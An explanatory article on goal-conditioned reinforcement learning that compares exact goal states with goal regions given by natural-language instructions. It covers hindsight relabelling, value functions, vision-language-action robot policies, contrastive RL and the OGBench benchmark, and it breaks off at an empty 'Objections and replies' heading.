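# Natural-language instructions as goals for reinforcement learning agents: single goal states and goal regions

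## How a reinforcement learning agent is given a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. In robotics the agent controls a machine, and a user has to tell it what the machine should do. Suppose a robot arm stands over a table with a red ball and a blue block on it. The user can type "put the red ball left of the blue block", or can show the arm a photograph of the finished table. These are different tasks for the agent, though a person might treat them as the same request. The photograph shows one arrangement, with the ball, the block and even an irrelevant coffee cup in particular positions. The sentence is true of many arrangements, and the agent can meet the goal by producing any of them.

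The photograph gives the agent a *goal state*, one particular state that it must reach, usually within a small tolerance. The sentence gives it a *goal region*, a set of states, any of which counts as success. The effect of this difference depends on how the goal enters the learning process.

### States, actions and reward

A *state* describes the world at one moment. Here it consists of the positions of the ball and the block and the angles of the arm's joints. An *action* is something the agent can do in one time step, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. After each action the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The designer writes the function that computes the reward, and in the standard scheme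 only this function specifies the task.

The agent should collect as much reward as possible over time, not just at the next step. Later rewards usually count for less, which is called *discounting*. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.98, a reward of 1 counts as about 0.82 if it is ten steps away and 0.36 if it is fifty steps away, so an agent that can reach the same reward by two routes will prefer the shorter one. The *return* is the discounted sum of all future rewards.

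The *value function* V(s) is the average return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent that has the Q-function of the best possible policy doesn't need to plan, because it can take the available action with the highest Q in each state.

Nobody hands the agent this function, so it has to estimate it. The estimate rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

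Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If chance affects what follows, the right-hand side is an average. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, starts from arbitrary guesses and moves Q(s, a) a little towards the right-hand side after every action. Information about a reward therefore spreads backwards from the state where the agent found it to the states that lead there, which can't begin until the agent finds a reward.

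### The goal as an input

The agent described so far has one task. If the task changes to moving the ball to the right of the block, the designer must write a new reward function, and the old Q-values no longer apply. *Goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning avoids this by making the goal, g, an input. The reward becomes R(s, a, g), and the policy becomes a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g). The value functions also take g as an input. The physics doesn't depend on g, since a ball rolls the same way whatever the agent is trying to do with it.

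In the simplest version, the reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. V(s, g) is then roughly the agent's success rate at reaching goal g from state s, discounted for delay, as *Phasic Self-Imitative Reduction for Sparse-Reward Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

The idea goes back to Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, who studied agents whose goals change while they run, such as delivery robots. Kaelbling's algorithm dropped the reward and stored an estimate of distance, the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent begins with action a. A companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, describes an addition that later work has often returned to. After each step, the agent updates its distance estimate for every possible goal, including those it was not pursuing, because a step towards a door is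 also evidence about how to reach a window. With this addition, the agent needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning to learn to reach changing goals.

This required a table with one entry for each combination of state, action and goal. A grid of 100 squares with four possible moves needs 40,000 entries if any square can be the goal, and a table indexed by camera images would be impractically large. An intermediate design, called Horde, replaced the table with a separate value function for each goal, but what it learned about one goal did not carry over to the others.

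*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaces the collection with a single function, V(s, g; θ), which takes both a state s and a goal g. The function is typically a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. It can generalise because goals resemble one another, as states do. For example, the route to a spot near the window is mostly the same as the route to the window. In one of the paper's designs, one network turns the state into a list of numbers and another turns the goal into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the value.

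They tested this on a maze of four rooms. The network was trained only on goals in three of the rooms, with the correct values supplied, and still produced values that led the agent to goals in the fourth. Training had included the fourth room's states, but never as goals. The test is modest, but a table would have failed it because it would have had no learned values for goals in the fourth room.

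In principle, this function could take almost anything as g. Schaul and colleagues mention sets of goal states and continuous goal regions, but in most of their experiments a goal was a single state. They set aside "the thorny issue of where goals come from".

### Learning from failed attempts

A success-or-failure reward is easier to design because it requires only a *success check*, a test of whether the agent has met the goal. The designer doesn't have to work out how much credit partial progress deserves. But the reward gives the agent no information until it first succeeds, which may never happen.

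*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) uses a toy problem to show how quickly sparse rewards become an obstacle to learning. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target. The task is simple, but 40 bits have about a trillion arrangements, and an agent that flips bits at random is very unlikely to reach the right one. In the paper's experiment, a standard deep Q-learning agent solved the task only for rows of up to 13 bits.

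Failure can also mislead an agent that sometimes succeeds. If a robot stacks cubes perfectly but knocks the tower over with its last movement, it receives a reward of zero. *Phasic Self-Imitative Reduction* points out that this zero counts against every action in the attempt, including the good ones.

One remedy is a *shaped* reward, which rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal. This works for the bit-flipping task. But Andrychowicz and colleagues tried a range of distance-based rewards on three tasks with a simulated robot arm, and none of them worked on any task. They suggest two reasons. First, the agent learns to optimise closeness, which differs from what the success check measures. Second, a penalty for moving an object the wrong way can teach an agent that can't yet control the object precisely not to touch it at all, which they saw happen.

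Their own remedy is *hindsight relabelling*, in which the agent reuses an attempt as if the goal had been something it actually achieved. Suppose the red ball lies at the 10 cm mark of a ruler along the table's edge and the goal is the 30 cm mark. The agent gets 0 for a push that leaves the ball at 30 cm and −1 for any other push. After three pushes, the ball stops at 22 cm.

| Push | Ball moves | Reward if the goal is 30 cm | Reward if the goal is 22 cm |
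|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 → 14 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 14 → 19 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 19 → 22 cm | −1 | 0 |

The agent first stores the three steps in its memory, each with the goal of 30 cm and a reward of −1. If all its experience is like this, then with γ = 0.98 the Q-value of every action approaches −50, the discounted sum of an endless series of −1 rewards, and the agent can't tell good pushes from bad ones.

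The algorithm then looks up which goal the final state does satisfy, 22 cm, and stores the same three steps again with that goal and recomputed rewards. The agent can now learn from these steps how to send a ball to 22 cm. The third push has a value of 0 (assuming the agent then leaves the ball alone), the second −1, and the first −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98.

The agent was told to reach 30 cm but reached 22 cm, and relabelling counts the attempt as a success at reaching 22 cm. Because the goal is an input to the network, what the agent learns about reaching 22 cm partly applies to 25 cm. Its next attempt may end at 25 cm, and relabelling turns that into a success too. The range of goals the agent can reach grows until it includes 30 cm.

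The trick is valid because the goal affected which pushes the agent chose but not how the ball rolled. It requires an *off-policy* learning algorithm such as Q-learning, meaning one that can learn from actions that another policy chose.

With relabelling, the bit-flipping agent could handle 50 bits instead of 13. A simulated robot arm had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The learning algorithm alone solved none of these tasks, but with relabelling it solved all three almost perfectly. To do well on sliding, it had to relabel each step with several states from later in the same attempt, not only the last one. The margins for success were fairly generous, at 7 cm for a box and 20 cm for a puck. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two trials out of five, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with noise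 in its position readings. Five trials are not many, but the simulated results leave little doubt that relabelling caused the improvement.

In the original paper, Andrychowicz and colleagues define a goal by a *goal predicate*, a yes-or-no test f_g(s) on states, and any state that passes is a success. The goal can therefore be one exact state or a set of states. For one exact state, the test is s = g. Their example of a looser goal is a point on a plane where only the horizontal coordinate matters, so f_g((x, y)) is 1 whenever x = g, whatever the value of y. Their robot tasks also used looser goals. The full state included every joint angle and velocity of the arm and the rotation of the object, but the goal specified only the object's position.

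The method needs a way to find, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. This is trivial when goals are positions but harder when they are sentences, because a person or a system has to supply a true description of what happened.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes hindsight relabelling as still the most common form of goal relabelling, but returns to Kaelbling's older approach of updating every goal at every step. Its network takes only the state as input and outputs values for a whole list of goals at once. With 512 goals in the computer game Craftax, this slowed training by 34 per cent compared with learning about one goal at a time. Relabelling each step 512 times was 264 times slower than this method.

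### Imitation, and the robots of today

Most current robots learned chiefly by *imitation* instead, which *PRISM* (2026) calls the dominant approach to robot manipulation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019), an imitation learner sees no rewards, only recordings of somebody else acting. In the basic method, behaviour cloning, people steer the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts π to give high probability to what they did in each state. If each recording has a label such as "pick up the can", the label can serve as g, and the result is a *language-conditioned policy*, a goal-conditioned policy whose goal input is a sentence.

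The policy is still written π(a | s, g), but in behaviour cloning the goal g is only an input. In reinforcement learning, g is also used in the reward, to test whether the agent met the goal. Behaviour cloning doesn't test whether the ball ended up left of the block, so the words mean whatever people did in recordings with that label. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, even describes the instruction as an optional input to the policy.

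The leading design of this kind is the *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) introduced the term at Google DeepMind in *RT-2*. They took models that had already learned from web data to answer questions about images, and trained them further to answer what action a robot should take to carry out an instruction. The model answers with eight whole numbers. Six encode how far the robot's hand should move and turn, one sets the gripper, and one ends the attempt. The policy is supposed to end the attempt when it has succeeded, and it learns when to do this by imitation.

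The robot data came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months, and each demonstration was labeled with a short instruction made of a verb and one or more nouns. In about 6,000 trials, the models could follow commands that were not in those data, such as placing an object on a particular number. They had learned about numbers from web data, but their physical skills were limited to those in the demonstrations.

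Later VLAs differ mostly in how they produce movement. According to *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), OpenVLA still outputs actions as discrete symbols, while π0 has a separate component that generates short stretches of continuous motion.

A cloned policy is at best as good as its demonstrations, and its errors compound, because a small mistake puts the robot in a situation no demonstrator encountered, where its next choice is likely to be worse. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, therefore adds reinforcement learning. Its VLA first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then practised on real robots, with rewards that depended on how each attempt turned out and occasional corrections from a human operator. A second network learned to predict, from the camera images and the language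 command, how many steps remained until success. (Kaelbling's table stored a similar quantity, but for a goal state instead of a sentence.) The policy then learned from all the data, with an extra input that marked which actions had turned out better than predicted. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as much work in the same time and failed about half as often. In this system, at least, the reward again specifies the goal, so someone must judge whether the robot followed the instruction.

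Researchers disagree about what the goal g should be. Some would keep it as an exact target state, which leaves nothing to interpret. Others would give the agent an instruction and accept any state that satisfies it. Some prefer formulas in a formal language, which a program can check and combine, while others accept instructions but translate them into something more definite before the agent acts. Much of the disagreement is over evidence about whether a larger target makes control easier to learn, whether trained robots act on the words they receive, whether anyone can reliably check that a robot has done as told, and what happens to the things an instruction leaves unsaid.

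## What changes when the goal is a set of states

Let S be the set of states the world can be in. A goal region is a subset G of S, and its goal predicate f_G(s) is 1 if s belongs to G and 0 if it doesn't. The set is convenient for counting and proofs, but programmers write the predicate, because a program can use it to test one state without listing the rest of G.

When the goal is a region of states, an exact target is a region with one member. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* that instructions strictly generalise goal states. Their predicate tests whether a state satisfies an instruction, and for a goal state it only has to check whether the current state is close enough to the goal. A predicate can therefore represent any goal state, but most predicates have no single equivalent goal state.

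### Regions and tolerances

Accepting a result that is "close enough" turns even a single goal state into a set. Positions on a real table vary continuously, so a push will practically never leave the ball at exactly 30 cm. Designers therefore accept any position within some distance ε of the target, such as the 7 cm that Andrychowicz and colleagues allowed for a box. Infinitely many positions lie within that distance, so one could object that goal states and goal regions differ only in size.

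Jiang and colleagues answer that a goal region and a tolerance around a goal state have different purposes. They use "region" to mean states that meet an abstract criterion and are "possibly disjoint and far away from each other". In their example, a red ball can be in front of a blue cube in infinitely many arrangements that look very different to a camera. A tolerance has no such criterion and exists only because an agent can't hit a single point in a continuous space. A robot that could work to a tolerance of 1 cm instead of 7 cm would serve its user better. But if a designer cut "in front of the cube" down to a patch 1 cm wide, the robot would fail in many arrangements that the user would have been happy with.

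*Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Röder, Eppe and Wermter, 2022) defines one reward for goal states and another for instructions. Both are 0 for success and −1 otherwise. For a goal state, success means that the achieved position is within a distance ε of the target. For an instruction, the reward replaces this distance test with a condition that is true in every state the sentence describes. If the instruction is to reach the green cube, the gripper must touch the cube without moving either object in the scene too far.

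A region can also need a tolerance of its own. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, describe the state as a list of numbers and add a second list, q, of ones and zeros, which marks the numbers that count. The goal set is

G(g, q) = {s′ : q ⊙ s′ = q ⊙ g}

Here g is a reference state, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so any number that q marks 0 drops out of the comparison. The designer uses q to exclude *nuisance variables*, parts of the state that don't matter to the task but that an exact target would still fix. If q marks only a cube's position with 1s, the arm may end up anywhere. Without a tolerance, setting q to all ones leaves g as the only goal state. The designer sets the tolerance ε separately, and a state passes if its mean squared error over the numbers marked 1 is at most ε.

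### Counting states on a grid

Suppose the table is a grid of 5 by 5 cells, and the ball and the block occupy different cells. The ball can be in any of 25 cells and the block in any of the remaining 24, which makes 600 states.

On a grid with five rows and five columns, the goal "the ball is in a column left of the block" is a region of 250 states. There are 10 ways to place the ball in a column left of the block's, and each object can be in any of the five rows, which gives 10 × 5 × 5 states. A speaker who says "left of" may well mean that the two objects should also be in the same row. The region then has 10 × 5 = 50 states, because one choice of row fixes both objects.

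| Goal | States that satisfy it | Share of all 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a column left of the block | 250 | 42% |
| The same, and in the same row | 50 | 8% |
| One exact arrangement | 1 | 0.2% |

An agent that scattered the objects at random would meet the first goal 42 per cent of the time. If each attempt began from a random arrangement, the goal would already be met equally often, so a 42 per cent success rate could mean that the agent did nothing. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues give a version of the reward that rewards the agent only if the instruction was unsatisfied before the action and satisfied after it.

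The region with 50 states is also an example of a disjoint region, because it consists of five disconnected sets of 10 states, one for each row. If the agent moves one object by one cell at a time, it can slide the ball and the block through all 10 arrangements within a row without breaking the condition. To get to another row, it has to move one of them first, which breaks the condition because they are then in different rows.

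The lists of ones and zeros that Vélez García and colleagues use cannot represent even the larger region. A state on the grid is four numbers, a row and a column for each object. Marking a single number, such as the ball's column, gives the largest possible set, which has 5 × 24 = 120 states, while "left of" has 250. "Left of" does not fit because it compares two numbers without fixing either. A designer could add a fifth number to the state that is 1 whenever the ball is left of the block, but that number would be the goal predicate itself.

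The grid has 600 goal states, so it has 2⁶⁰⁰ regions, a number with 181 digits. Very few of these regions have a short description, and people have words for only a tiny fraction of them.

### What the best possible agent can achieve

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, which ends the attempt. Let V*(s, G) be the value of starting in state s and following the best policy for region G. Enlarging G to G′ can't lower this value. Whenever the best policy for G would reach G, it also reaches G′, possibly earlier. It therefore earns at least as much under the new goal, and the best policy for G′ does at least as well.

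This argument also works when the dynamics are random. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result that holds for any rewards and random dynamics. If a new task's reward is always the larger of two other tasks' rewards, its optimal value is at least the larger of their optimal values.

A large region can still be hard to reach. Adding states that the agent can't reach doesn't change the value, and one nearby state can give a higher value than 250 distant ones. Only experiments can show whether an agent in training will learn to reach the larger region faster. Enlarging the region can also raise the value just by making the test for success more lenient, which doesn't help a user who wanted the smaller region all along.

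When every action has exactly one possible outcome, the value of a region is the value of its best member:

V*(s, G) = max V*(s, g), over all g in G

Each plan then leads to one known end state. The best plan for the region ends in some member g, and no plan for any other member is better, so the region's value is the highest value among its members. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for agents that are penalized for each step instead of discounting future rewards. In their four-room maze, each step subtracts 0.1 from the total reward and reaching the goal adds 2. If one acceptable goal is five steps away and another is twelve, their values are 1.5 and 0.8, and the region's value is 1.5.

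Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that an ordinary value function stores only the 1.5. It holds no information about the second goal, which is a problem if the first one later stops being acceptable. They replace it with an *extended value function*, which stores how good each action is for every possible goal. The agent can always recover the ordinary value by taking the maximum over all goals.

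The maximum rule can fail if the attempt doesn't end when the agent reaches the goal. *A tale of two goals* (2025) notes that whether it ends there depends on the task. In pole balancing, for example, the pole has to stay in the goal state until the time is up. Suppose a region consists of two states, g₁ and g₂, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the region. The agent can't stand still, but it can move back and forth between the two states. With γ = 0.98, the value of the region is 1/(1 − γ) = 50. If only one of the states is the goal, the agent gets a reward only every second step, so the value is about 25. The region's value is therefore about twice that of its best member, even though nothing here is random.

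### When chance decides where the agent ends up

Chance has a similar effect even when the attempt ends at the goal. Suppose a robot has one push to get the ball into a tray, and a ridge separates the left tray (g₁) from the right tray (g₂). The table gives the probability of success for each action and goal.

| Action | Left tray (g₁) | Right tray (g₂) | Either tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: push the ball onto the ridge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
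| b: aim left | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| c: aim right | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

*A Value Function Space Approach for Hierarchical Planning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2024) shows that without discounting, these probabilities are also the values. The best action is b for the left tray and c for the right tray, but a for "either tray". The region has a value of 1.0, compared with 0.7 for each of its members.

The formula for a goal's value in *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains this. For a fixed policy, the (discounted) probability of reaching the goal is a sum over all the states that satisfy it. The sum includes action a's 0.5 for each tray, while the maximum rule uses the value for only one tray at a time. An agent that chooses a tray before it pushes will succeed at most 70 per cent of the time.

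Adding the values for the single trays, instead of taking their maximum, gives the right answer for a, b and c, but not in general. Another action, d, has a 0.5 chance of stopping the ball just in front of the trays, where the robot can tip it safely into either one. Otherwise the ball is lost. Like a, d is worth 0.5 for the left tray and 0.5 for the right tray. But for "either tray", a is worth 1 and d is worth only 0.5, because d loses the ball half the time. Two actions can therefore have the same value for every single goal and different values for the region, so no formula that uses only the single-goal values can be right for both.

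An agent may then have to learn regions one by one. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows this with its own counterexample. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the agent can learn each goal separately, and combining them takes work proportional to the number of goals wanted. If outcomes are random, in the worst case each set of goals has its own best policy. Two trays form only three non-empty sets, but 20 goals form more than a million.

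It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that when they tried their method with random dynamics, the resulting policies were optimal or very close to it. This is probably because their agent takes the maximum again at every step, so if it slips towards a different goal, it can switch to that one. It still can't choose action a in advance because either outcome will do. The loss is likely to be large when a single irreversible action decides the outcome, as in a throw, and small when the agent can correct itself as it goes.

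### One state can satisfy many goals

If goals are exact states, each state satisfies only one goal, itself. Regions overlap, so a state can satisfy several goals, and each state on the grid belongs to exactly half of the regions. Matthews and colleagues show a single frame of Craftax in which the player has a stone pickaxe, is carrying five pieces of wood and has a furnace to the right, each of which is a separate goal in their list. Many other states also satisfy each of these goals. Some learning methods assume that every state corresponds to exactly one goal, so they need changes to handle overlapping regions. Exact targets would be no use in Craftax because the game generates a new world for each attempt and the agent never sees the same observation twice.

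Because goal sets overlap, an agent can learn more from one attempt through hindsight relabelling. Vélez García and colleagues observe that an agent that reaches a state has shown it can reach every goal set containing that state. An attempt that leaves the ball in column 2 and the block in column 4 of the same row is a success for "left of", for "in the same row" and for "ball in column 2". The designer has to decide which of these goals to use. Vélez García and colleagues pick q at random during training. Röder and colleagues attach a new instruction only when the robot has interacted with the wrong object, since in most other states it has done nothing that an instruction would describe.

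### There is no obvious distance to a sentence

If the goal is a position, the designer can measure how many centimetres the ball is from it and give partial credit. Jiang and colleagues point out that sentences have no comparable measure. Wording is a poor guide to how close two goals are, because "the ball is left of the block" and "the ball is right of the block" differ by one word but have no states in common. "The block is right of the ball" describes the same 250 states as the first sentence. For their experiments, Jiang and colleagues turned 600 instructions into more than 10,000 by paraphrasing and substituting synonyms.

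One can still define the distance from a state to a region as the number of steps to the nearest state in the region. A designer could compute this distance for "left of" by counting columns, but every new predicate would need its own formula. An agent with Kaelbling's table of distances could take the minimum over all states in the region if it knew which states those were. The alternative is to estimate the distance from experience, as Physical Intelligence's step-predicting network does.

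### The agent chooses where to stop

A person who gives a region instead of an exact target leaves the agent to choose the final state from that region. Because of discounting or step penalties, the agent will normally choose the state it can reach soonest or with the smallest total penalty.

Suppose the ball is in row 1, column 4 of the grid and the block is in row 3, column 3. The agent can put the ball left of the block in two moves, by moving the ball two cells left, the block two cells right, or the ball one cell left and the block one cell right. With γ = 0.98, each of these solutions is worth 0.96. An exact target with the ball in the top left corner and the block in the bottom right would take seven moves and be worth 0.87. The three short solutions all satisfy the instruction and earn the same reward, so which one the agent learns depends on chance during training.

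The success check treats all states in a region alike, but they may differ in what the agent can do next. Lei and colleagues assume in their theory that the agent can get between any two states that satisfy the same goal, and that these states are about equally good starting points for other goals. This is plausible in their examples, where the goal is a position and the states differ only in things like speed or joint angles. It is much less plausible for a goal such as "clear the middle of the table", because the block could end up at the table's edge or on the floor, where the arm may be unable to pick it up.

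Planning researchers used goals that many different states could satisfy long before goal-conditioned learning existed. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a robot planner whose goals are logical formulas that the final state must satisfy, and a formula can leave most of that state open. One example goal requires three boxes to be in the same place but doesn't name the place, and the planner's solution is to push two of them to the third.

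## The case for exact target states

Many researchers who train goal-reaching agents prefer exact targets, mainly because they need no labeling. Suppose a robot arm moves around a table for 100 steps while a computer records every state. The arm reached every later state from each earlier one, so the recording contains 5,050 pairs of a starting state and a goal the arm reached from it. If the goals were sentences, a person or a trained model would have to describe what happened.

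*Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) used 7,000 robot demonstrations with instructions and 47,000 without. A policy that takes a photograph as its goal can train on all 54,000, because any image from a demonstration can be the target for the steps before it.

Language models learn from raw text by predicting the next word. In *OGBench*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) propose an equivalent for control, in which an agent learns to reach any state in a dataset from any other in as few steps as possible. This needs no rewards or domain knowledge, and an agent that could do it would have had to learn a great deal about how its world works.

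An exact target also leaves nothing to interpret, and users aren't limited by a vocabulary in what they can ask for. In one of Park and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm faces a panel of 24 buttons, each with two states, and any of the 16,777,216 possible patterns can be the goal. In another, the agent has to reproduce a picture on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. A sentence that specified such a picture would be very long. The agent doesn't have to work out which object a word refers to, either. As He and Myers point out, it can compare a goal image pixel by pixel with what its camera shows.

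### A distance learned from experience

Two states also have a natural distance between them, the number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, write the value of the best policy as V*(s, g) = γᵈ, where d is this distance. If w is any state along the way, then

V*(s, g) ≥ V*(s, w) · V*(w, g)

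because going through w can't be shorter than the shortest route. An agent can therefore build long routes out of short ones. The rule uses w twice, as the goal of the first leg and as the start of the second. An exact state can be both. A region is harder to use in this way, because the agent might enter it at a point from which the second leg is long or impossible.

The agent can learn how close states are to each other from its own recordings. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) train a network to recognise which pairs of states occurred close together in time. If a robot sets out for point B and ends up at point C, their method relabels the attempt as one aimed at C. It also checks how close C is to B and, if they are far apart, makes the robot's actions less likely when the goal is B. The designer doesn't need to supply a reward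 or a distance formula. Their motivating example is a rover on a distant planet, where engineers can't list every worthwhile goal before launch.

### Contrastive reinforcement learning

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds a complete learning algorithm from these free goals. A network learns a score f(s, a, g), which is high if taking action a in state s makes the agent more likely than usual to be in state g later. The method is called "contrastive" because the network learns this score by distinguishing states that actually came later from random ones.

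The algorithm draws a state s and an action a from the agent's memory. It then picks a state g⁺ that really did follow, by looking k steps ahead in the same attempt. The number k is random and takes each value with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹. With γ = 0.98 it averages 50, but the very next state is still the likeliest choice. The algorithm also picks a state g⁻ from the future of some other, randomly chosen state and action. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average of

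log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term rewards high scores for real futures and the second rewards low scores for random ones. As in Schaul and colleagues' design, the score combines two lists of numbers, here one for the state and action and one for the goal.

Let p(g | s, a) be the discounted probability of being in g after taking action a in s, and let p(g) be how often g turns up among future states in general. If a classifier sees equal numbers of real and random futures, its best estimate that g is real is p(g | s, a) / (p(g | s, a) + p(g)). Setting σ(f) equal to this gives the ideal score:

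f*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that p(g | s, a) is the Q-function for a reward equal to (1 − γ) times the probability of being in g at the next step. The network has therefore learned a Q-function, up to a factor that depends only on the goal, without receiving any reward.

Suppose the goal is to have the ball at the 30 cm mark, and this state makes up 1 per cent of all futures. A hard push that raises the figure to 6 per cent scores log 6, or about 1.8, and a gentle push that raises it to 2 per cent scores log 2, or about 0.7. A second network, the policy, learns to choose actions with high scores, so it learns to push hard. Training the policy doesn't require the 1 per cent figure, because it is the same for both pushes.

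This Q-function differs from the one the agent needs because its probabilities come from everything the agent did while pursuing various goals, not from what it would do if it were heading for g. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy improves if the algorithm discards examples where this difference matters a lot. But discarding them sometimes hurt performance, so they left the step out of their main experiments.

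The method still taught a simulated arm to move an object from one bin to another using only camera images. The arm succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts, but none of the other methods tested made any progress. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) went further and gave the agent one difficult state to pursue from the start, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals, and the agent still developed useful skills.

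However, Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ViSA* that the agent gets most of its examples from states that are easy to reach, so its scores for other states are unreliable. They add training examples from late in each attempt. With these examples, a real three-fingered robot hand turned a valve to the requested angle about 60 per cent of the time, roughly one and a half times the success rate of ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning.

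### Why the method assumes one goal per state

The algorithm gets a positive example by taking a future state and extracting the goal it represents. This is the state itself if goals are full states, or the ball's position if goals are ball positions. Each state yields exactly one goal in both cases, and Matthews and colleagues note that contrastive reinforcement learning can't handle other kinds of goal without modification.

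When goals are sentences, several can be true of the same state, and the algorithm has no rule for choosing between them. Negative examples are a bigger problem, because a randomly drawn sentence may well be true of the future that the action leads to, and training would then lower a score that should be high. This hardly ever happens with exact states, since two randomly drawn states in a continuous world are almost never identical.

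Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *PRTS* when they trained a vision-language-action model contrastively, because all the steps of a demonstration share one instruction with each other and with other demonstrations of the same task. They stopped treating instructions from the same task as negative examples, and gave more weight to steps near the end of a demonstration, where the robot is about to finish. This works if every demonstration has a task label and ends in success, so it needs some of the annotation that exact states avoid.

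### OGBench

*OGBench*, by Park and colleagues, introduces a benchmark of the same name for testing such agents. The agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without rewards and can't practise. In most tasks it controls a simulated body in a maze or a robot arm that moves cubes, opens drawers or presses buttons. Each task has five test goals, and the agent's score is its average success rate on them.

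The recordings rarely contain a complete solution. In some of the maze datasets, no recording covers more than four cells, and the agent has to join up to eight recordings. The longest routes take about 3,000 steps. The table gives some of the original results for contrastive reinforcement learning and for the best of the six methods Park and colleagues tried.

| Task | Contrastive RL | Best of six methods |
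|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 83% | 91% |
| The same, from camera images | 84% | 84% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3% | 12% |
| Arm with one cube | 19% | 68% |
| Arm with four cubes | 0% | 0% |

One maze has teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, which may be a dead end. One method learns distances that obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two states is never greater than the distance by way of a third. It steered a point through the ordinary large maze in 86 per cent of attempts, but through a teleporter maze of the same size in only 4 per cent. A learned distance can evidently be a poor guide when chance matters, because it treats a lucky jump as a short cut. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which estimates probabilities, did best of the six methods when the agent in the teleporter maze was a four-legged robot, succeeding in 53 per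 cent of attempts.

Distant goals are harder to reach even when actions have predictable results. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an agent on a line that compares the estimated values of stepping left and stepping right. If the typical error in these estimates is 10 per cent of the distance to the goal, their formula gives an 8 per cent chance of stepping the wrong way when the goal is 10 steps away. At 100 steps the chance is 44 per cent, close to that of a random choice. Intermediate goals every 10 steps reduce the chance of a wrong step to 16 per cent at most. Their method generates these intermediate states with a diffusion model, a type of model often used to generate images, and improves performance most in mazes.

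Jeon and Lee instead change the order in which the agent learns. Their algorithm repeatedly halves a recording until only single steps are left, then learns the values of short pieces before longer ones. A recording of 1,000 steps needs about ten rounds of combining, so errors have fewer chances to build up. A second training objective joins pieces from different recordings. On the five hardest long-distance tasks they tested, the method raised the best average success rate from 55 to 64 per cent.

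Handling objects is still difficult. *QHyer* (2026) reports an average of 41.6 per cent on a set of tasks that includes the cubes, compared with 10.0 to 28.7 per cent for four other recent methods. The method succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts with one cube and 56 per cent with two. The paper attributes part of the gap to the fact that some of the other methods had previously done well under conditions such as very large datasets or goals already stripped of irrelevant detail. Some results reported under the OGBench name don't involve reaching arbitrary states. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026), for example, uses a variant with one fixed goal per task and an ordinary reward.

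Even the main version of OGBench, which gives the agent a full state as its goal, checks only part of that state at test time. In a maze, the success check covers only the body's location, and in the cube tasks it covers only the cubes. A robot that reaches the right place in a maze with its legs in the wrong position still passes. Agents trained on goal states are therefore scored on whether they reach a goal region.

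### Objections and replies

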